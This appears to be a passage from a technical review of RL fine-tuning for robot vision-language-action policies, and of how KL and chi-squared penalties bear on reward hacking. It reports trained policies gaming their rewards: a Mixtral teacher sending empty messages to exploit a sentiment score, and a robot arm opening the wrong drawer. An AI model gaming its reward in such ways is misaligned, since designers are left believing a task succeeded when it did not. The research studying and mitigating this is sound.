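If actions range from −1 to 1, the VLA outputs 0.2 and the limit $\xi$ is 0.5, the robot's action can be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7. The correction network explores near the VLA's action, and a value network learns from the sparse reward which corrections help. As in RLPD, half of each training batch comes from the buffer of successes and half from the robot's new attempts.

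In the second stage, the VLA controls the robot for a random number of steps, and then the corrected policy takes over. The recordings therefore start from situations the VLA gets into and show how to recover from the bad ones. In the third stage, the VLA learns to imitate the recordings from all the tasks together, after which it no longer needs the correction network.

The second stage mattered on a real robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned the VLA π0 on 200 recordings from one of three sources and tested it on 30 attempts at picking up a cube.

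| Source of the recordings | Successes out of 30 |
|---|---|
| People steering the robot | 10 |
| A policy trained with RLPD | 16 |
| PLD | 30 |

The first two versions often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. People and the RLPD policy had never let the cube get there, so their recordings didn't show how to recover. All three versions inserted a peg in 30 out of 30 attempts.

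A simpler method is to train the VLA to imitate its own successes, without a correction network. On the 90 simulated tasks of LIBERO-90, this gave a success rate of 48.8%, compared with 81.5% for human demonstrations and 87.1% for PLD. The VLA's own successes contain only actions it already takes, so it probably gains little from copying them. PLD's advantage over human demonstrations was smaller on new tasks. After training on a tenth of the tasks, the VLA succeeded on 24.4% of attempts at the others with PLD and 21.4% with human demonstrations. Human demonstrations were better than PLD on longer tasks that combined several skills.

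The paper's abstract reports gains of over 50% on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, but only one of the four tasks improved that much. The four-task average rose by about 25 percentage points, from 71.8% to 96.6%.

Xiao and colleagues also tried penalizing every step, as RECAP does. A small penalty sped up learning on two of eight tasks and made little difference on the rest, while a large one seriously hurt performance. RECAP's value network learned from many successful demonstrations before practice began, so the penalty may harm it less than it harms a correction network that is still exploring.

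### Early unlearning

PLD's success rate fell at the start of training, then recovered. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes such drops to the switch from recorded data to live practice. A value network trained on recordings is often trained to give low estimates for unfamiliar actions, and the estimates it learns from live rewards are on a different scale.

Suppose a good grasp succeeds 80% of the time but the value network estimates its value at 0.3. The robot tries a worse grasp, which succeeds half the time, and the network learns to estimate its value at 0.5. The policy then switches to the worse grasp, and switches back only after the estimate for the good grasp rises above 0.5. Jump-Start RL avoids a different failure, in which the value network starts out random.

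FORCE adds a warm-up between the two phases. The current policy makes a small batch of attempts, and the value network trains on these together with the recordings, still keeping its estimates cautious. This gives the network sensible values for the states the policy reaches. The policy also trains during the warm-up, but it imitates only successful attempts.

During live practice, before the policy copies a stored action, FORCE compares that action's estimated value with the average for several alternatives drawn from the current policy. If the stored action is worse, the policy imitates the above-average alternatives instead. According to Zhang and colleagues, FORCE raised success rates by 79 percentage points, beat earlier reinforcement learning methods by 10% and trained 32.5% faster, without human corrections. However, the filter relies entirely on the value network, so it selects a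 jerky movement for imitation if the network overrates that movement.

### Getting more from each outcome

One success label for hundreds of actions is a weak training signal. One way to strengthen it is self-distillation, where a VLA with extra information teaches the same VLA without it. In *ROAD-VLA*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first gave the teacher this information as text or other context, such as demonstrations, past experience or a high-level plan, but none of these worked well. The researchers describe a gap between symbolic guidance and low-level actions. For example, advice to "approach from the left" doesn't specify which motor commands to send.

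ROAD-VLA builds the teacher from the VLA's own action probabilities, raising those of actions with a high estimated advantage. For example, if the VLA gives two actions 50% each, adding 0.5 to the better one's score before the scores are converted to probabilities raises its probability to 62%. The student learns to match the new probabilities, which are never far from its current ones. ROAD-VLA did better than PPO in nearly all settings across seven simulated and modified manipulation environments. Like FORCE, it needs good advantage estimates, so it spreads information from the sparse reward over more actions without adding new information.

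*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) splits the outcome into two questions. One part of its value network estimates the probability $p_v$ that the attempt can still succeed. The other estimates how many steps remain. Each action then gets a weight in the imitation loss:

$$g = 1 + \tanh\big((1-p_v)\,A_v + p_v\,A_e\big)$$

$A_v$ is the change in the log-odds of success, and $A_e$ is the number of steps gained compared with the prediction. The weight depends mostly on $A_v$ when success is in doubt, and mostly on speed, measured by $A_e$, when success is likely.

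A possible drawback is that the policy imitates a risky action more than a slow one. Suppose $p_v$ is 0.9. An action that wastes one step gets a weight of 0.28, while an action that lowers the chance of success to 0.5 gets 0.78 if the expected time is otherwise on schedule. In practice, a slipping grasp would usually lengthen the expected time too, which would lower its weight.

Other work reduces how much practice the robot needs. *EXPO-FT* (2026) reports highly reliable performance on a range of manipulation tasks after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data. A person still has to reset the scene between attempts, so the whole process probably takes longer than that. Running and training a model with billions of parameters at a high control frequency also remains difficult.

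### Who decides what counts as success?

The label comes from a different place in each system.

| System | Source of the success label | Human work during practice |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleVLA-RL | simulator | none |
| FetchMan | simulator | none |
| RECAP | people | corrections and resets |
| PLD, in simulation | simulator | none |
| PLD, on a real arm | image classifier | moving the hole for the peg task |

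For the real arm, Xiao and colleagues added examples of false successes to the classifier's training data until the classifier reached 99% accuracy on each task.

False successes are especially harmful when an algorithm discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Suppose a policy never succeeds and 2% of its failures are labeled as successes. About 15% of groups of eight attempts will then contain at least one false success. The algorithm discards the other 85%, which are labeled correctly, and trains only on the groups with errors. A false success that is the only one in its group gets an advantage of +2.65.

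A correct success label does not record how the robot completed the task. In one RoboTwin task, the demonstrations showed the arm grasping a can, carrying it and putting it down next to a pot. After SimpleVLA-RL training, the arm pushed the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut" and present it as a discovery, since pushing is quicker and the task only requires the can to be moved. Pushing would be a fault if the can were open and full, but the simulator would still give a reward of 1, so the designer would have to notice the problem.

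The plain 0-or-1 reward also gives fast and slow successes the same score, as long as they finish in time. RECAP corrects this by penalizing each step. Its human raters also use criteria that include damage and stack stability for boxes, and fold quality for laundry. They can only judge visible damage, so they would miss a hard squeeze that leaves no mark.

A designer can make the label stricter, for example by counting an attempt as a success only if the contact force stays below 20 newtons, but a stricter label is harder to learn from. If a policy succeeds half the time but only a tenth of its successes stay under the limit, its starting success rate drops to 5%, and the share of groups containing both successes and failures drops from 99% to 34%. One solution is a curriculum that starts with the loose test and tightens it later.

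### Is practice in simulation enough?

Li and colleagues consider reinforcement learning in simulation a promising way to improve real robots, because simulated attempts are cheap and can run in parallel. SimpleVLA-RL and FetchMan both improved performance on real robots without using any recordings from them. SimpleVLA-RL raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 17.5% to 38.5%, with 50 trials per task. RLinf-VLA also reports an improvement in a preliminary real-world test.

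Amin and colleagues instead have robots practise where they will work. They argue that methods that apply PPO directly to a VLA are hard to extend efficiently to real robots. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that methods based on PPO or GRPO remain largely restricted to simulation because they need so many attempts. Needing so many attempts is a good reason not to run GRPO on a physical arm, but it doesn't rule out training in simulation and transferring the finished policy.

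A more serious objection is that simulated success can be a poor guide to real success. Rayyan and colleagues tried a different image-processing network in their imitation policy, which lowered simulated success from 67% to 42%. On the real robot, success fell from 56.7% to zero in about ten trials. SimpleVLA-RL's results list placing an empty cup at 94.2% in simulation and 10% on a real robot. (The paper's text names a different real task, handing over a block, for which the simulated rate was 57.8%.)

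The tasks also differ in how easy they are to simulate. FetchMan only walks to objects and picks them up, and the FetchMan paper notes that contact is harder to model than walking. RECAP's tasks involve cloth, liquids and cardboard sheets that stick together. RECAP had higher success rates on most of its tasks than either simulation-trained system had on real robots, but it was tested in the setting where it had practised, while FetchMan was tested in unfamiliar rooms.

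None of these studies tested both approaches on the same real task. For picking up rigid objects, simulated practice already produces a useful policy, and a short period of real practice could correct for the simulator's inaccuracies. For a crumpled shirt or a flattened box, a designer would probably still need hundreds of attempts on the real robot, labeled by a person.

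## Does staying close to a pretrained policy protect against a wrong reward?

A designer who fine-tunes a pretrained policy can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the new policy departs from the original, called the reference policy. The reference policy rarely does anything bizarre, so the penalty should discourage strange behaviour that happens to score well. Developers of language models commonly use such a penalty to prevent reward hacking, although *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training omits it. The penalty slows the growth of rare exploits, but it fails when an exploit earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty, and it gives little protection against mistakes that the reference policy already makes.

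### Reward minus a penalty

Suppose the policy makes a single choice among outcomes $y$. The designer maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy $\pi$ is from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces. At the best policy, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

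$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every outcome, solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes this derivation. In a task with many steps, each action's probability has the same form, but with the expected future reward minus future penalties in place of $R$, as in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026).

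Suppose a robot's attempts have three possible outcomes. A real success has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.30. An ordinary failure has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.699. An exploit, such as a motion that the reward model scores too highly, has a reward of 5 and a probability of 0.001. The table gives the best policy at three penalty strengths.

| Penalty strength | Success | Failure | Exploit | Average training reward |
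|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 49% | 42% | 9% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 3% | 88% | 4.50 |

Weakening the penalty improves the policy at first and then ruins it, while the training reward keeps rising. The success rate never exceeds about 49% at any penalty strength. If the training reward were capped at 1, the exploit and success would earn equal rewards, so the exploit would stay 300 times less likely than success at every strength, as it is under the reference policy. An outcome with exactly zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

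### Measuring hacking against the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. The training reward must first have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits, which excludes rewards unrelated to the task. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the training reward earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Skalse and colleagues' definition instead compares every pair of policies, so it counts almost any imperfect reward as hackable.

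In the example, the correlation is 0.94, so the training reward looks excellent on the reference policy's attempts. The policy at strength 0.5 is hacking by this definition, because its success rate fell from 30% to 9%. The policy at strength 1 exploits the reward in 9% of attempts but does not count as hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Let $\Delta$ be that gain and $\tilde\Delta$ the gain in training reward, with $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then

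$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde\Delta}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a single choice, it is the probability of each outcome. The bound guarantees that the policy at strength 1 gains at least 18.6 percentage points of success, and it gains 19.0. For the policy at strength 0.5, the bound allows a loss of up to 21.2 points, and the actual loss is 21.1.

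The researchers therefore suggest maximising the training reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.16, and the best policy succeeds 93% of the time and exploits the reward 7% of the time, which is far better than any KL penalty can achieve here. The $\chi^2$ penalty depends on the ratio of new to old probabilities, while KL depends only on its logarithm. Tripling the success rate incurs a small penalty under both, but making the exploit 67 times more common incurs a much larger one under $\chi^2$.

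But the designer has to know $r$ to set $\lambda$. Suppose the designer labels 500 attempts by the reference policy. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the exploit. If none does, the training reward and the true reward agree perfectly in the sample, so the estimate of $r$ is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero.

### Why similar actions aren't enough

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in the states that the new policy reaches. Small differences in action can add up to a large difference in where the robot ends up. If a policy moves the gripper 1 mm further left than the reference on each of 100 steps, each action is close to the reference's, but the gripper finishes 10 cm further left.

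Laidlaw and colleagues found this problem in the simulated glucose task that Pan and colleagues had used. The training reward favoured cheap treatment, so the policy gave slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a gain in true reward.

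Their method, ORPO, penalises differences in how often the two policies visit each state and action. No formula gives these frequencies for a neural network policy, so ORPO trains a second network to tell the policies' experience apart and calculates the penalty from its output. The table gives the true reward in five tasks, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns training reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

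| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

For the chatbot, each reply counts as a single choice, so penalising actions and penalising visited states are equivalent. Both penalties in the table prevented the collapse in every task. Penalising actions was enough in traffic, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it did little more than reproduce the reference policy. The results are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. The researchers found that strength by measuring the true reward, and a designer who could measure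 it during training would have less need for the penalty.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this work by training the policy for the worst true reward that still has correlation $r$ with the training reward. If the training reward $\tilde R$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, this is equivalent to maximising

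$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R]^2}$$

The subtraction inside the square root makes the guarantee tighter than ORPO's. For the robot policy at strength 1, it raises the guaranteed gain from 18.6 to 19.0 points, which equals the true gain.

On the same five kinds of task, the new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and following distance. The designer can then see from the worst-case weights which features the policy neglects. This version lost much of its advantage when the researchers evaluated it with features it had not used in training.

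Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's second network had not been trained enough, so some policies still visited states that the reference policy never reached. More training reduced these visits. In such states, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be, so neither method's guarantee covers them. The researchers also write that no principled way to choose $r$ exists yet. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in the glucose task.

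### Rewards with extreme errors

A policy can gain a lot of training reward even when its KL divergence from the reference policy is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential function, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme values come from errors in the reward, such a policy may do the task no better than the reference policy.

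Suppose that one attempt in $t^2$ earns more than $t$. A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a million attempts, and these attempts earn 2,000 on average. Raising their probabilities by the same factor, until they make up 1% of all attempts, adds about 20 to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Raising the frequency of rewards above a million to once in 100,000 attempts also adds about 20, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. If the chance of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats for either change.

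The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The version for policies also assumes that actions have predictable results and that the return depends only on the final state. Both assumptions hold for a language model writing a reply, but often don't hold for a robot.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They say independence probably doesn't hold in practice, because whatever produces a large error may also make the outcome worse.

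They examined two reward models for language and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for text that one of the models would overrate. If 1% of replies used the best text they found, the average reward would rise by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it cannot rule out worse cases.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail. Most success judges for robots already do this, because they output either 0 or 1, or a probability. The exploit in the three-outcome example shows that a limit of 5 can still be too high. A limit can also distort the task when extreme results matter, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading program that would ignore huge losses.

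### What an imitator fails to rule out

The reference policy is usually only an imitation of the human demonstrators. Suppose no demonstrator ever blocks the camera with the gripper, but the imitator does so with probability 0.001. A policy that blocks the camera in every attempt then has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator, even though its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

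Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that better imitation may not solve this. They study an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and prefers simple ones. Their argument has four steps:

1. For each explanation of how the demonstrators behave, there is another that is identical until some new kind of event occurs and then switches to maximising reward.
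2. The demonstrations can't distinguish the two, because the event has never happened.
3. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second explanation is only slightly longer, so the imitator must give it some probability.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm can follow the second explanation after the event, for a limited total KL cost.

More data affects the limit on the penalty only by making simple new events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows extremely slowly. Their argument matters most if near-maximal reward requires unacceptable behaviour, which they assume. The idealised imitator is impossible to compute, and real networks may generalise differently.

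They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a teacher, another played a student, and the teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Training limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student also sent empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages, because after those the original model also predicted more empty messages. With the 10-nat limit, the teacher sent empty messages less consistently.

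A KL divergence of ten nats is enough for a trained policy to always do something that the reference policy would do once in 22,000 attempts. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over the trained models' 85% of the time with the smaller KL budget and 89% with the larger one. The experiment did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general.

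The results also suggest that the total KL divergence matters more than the average per step. Empty messages were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget. For a robot that takes 500 actions, an average of 0.02 nats per action adds up to 10 nats.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible explanation of the demonstrators' behavior. The rest of the probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an action the demonstrators would never take gets a probability of zero. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Several networks trained on the same data might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

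### A test with real drawers

The strongest evidence from robots concerns a mistake that the reference policy already makes. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The starting policy opened it in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy with PPO, using either the reward model Robometer or the simulator's measure of task completion. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

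| Reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Policies trained with Robometer ended up about as far from the starting policy, in KL divergence, as policies trained with rewards that didn't have this problem, so the distance did not reveal the problem. The rising success rate did not reveal it either. If the true reward were success alone, this case would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

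The formula for the best policy explains the result. Most failures make little progress and get low scores, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress to the reward model. If the model gave both drawers the same score, the ratio of correct to wrong openings would stay at 17.2 to 14.1 at every penalty strength. With a very weak penalty, the low-scoring failures would disappear, and the arm would open the correct drawer 55% of the time and the wrong one 45%.

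The formula strictly applies to a simpler version of the experiment, in which the network stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 sequences of random numbers that determined its actions. But it also led to a correct prediction for full fine-tuning on a second task, stacking a red cube with a decoy beside it. In this task, picking up the decoy mainly replaced picking up the correct cube, so the researchers compared the scores of those two outcomes and predicted that stacks with the wrong cube would increase in one of three arrangements. They rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

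The drawer problem also appeared on a real arm. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's reward. Luo and colleagues improved the reward by re-rendering each simulated attempt so that any object the instruction didn't name stayed in its original place, and opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training with this reward kept the gain in success and lowered the wrong-drawer rate on the real arm to 10.8%.

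### What else carries over to robots?

The experiments on penalising visited states did not include a manipulation task, so any benefit for manipulation is inferred. The method would be harder to apply to a camera-based robot, because the second network would have to compare images and might react as strongly to a change in lighting as to a dangerous arm position.

Temporary guidance from a teacher does not protect against a wrong reward after it ends. Once VLAJS switches off its teacher, nothing in the objective discourages the policy from exploiting the reward. This is an inference, since Moroncelli and colleagues did not test a faulty reward. Removing the teacher quickly worked best for Schmitt and colleagues, but their reward measured the task well. If the reward is wrong, the same schedule removes the protection just as the student becomes good at finding exploits.

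Keeping a strong penalty can also limit what a policy learns, as experiments have partly confirmed. In Schmitt and colleagues' work, student agents stopped improving near the teacher's level when the teacher's influence was permanent. In Cohen and colleagues' language-model experiment, a weak fixed penalty stopped having an effect once the model found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept the model from learning at all, so they used a budget instead.

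No penalty setting can solve this completely, because the penalty in the formula depends only on how unusual the behaviour is. If the third outcome in the first table were an effective new grasp instead of an exploit, with the same reward of 5 and probability of 0.001, the numbers would be identical, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit would suppress the grasp too.

A reference policy also reproduces its demonstrators' habits. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) assumes in its analysis that the demonstrators are close to optimal, but people steering a robot by remote control may not be. A related case arose in Jülg and colleagues' tool tasks, where students copied teachers that moved the cube without the tool.

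Habits that don't affect the success label are harder to remove. Suppose the reference policy pushes too hard in 90% of its successful plug insertions, and the reward is 1 for any insertion. Hard and gentle insertions earn the same reward, so according to the formula, 90% of successes will still be too hard after training, whatever the penalty strength. To change that share, the designer needs either a reward that depends on force or demonstrations from people who push more gently.
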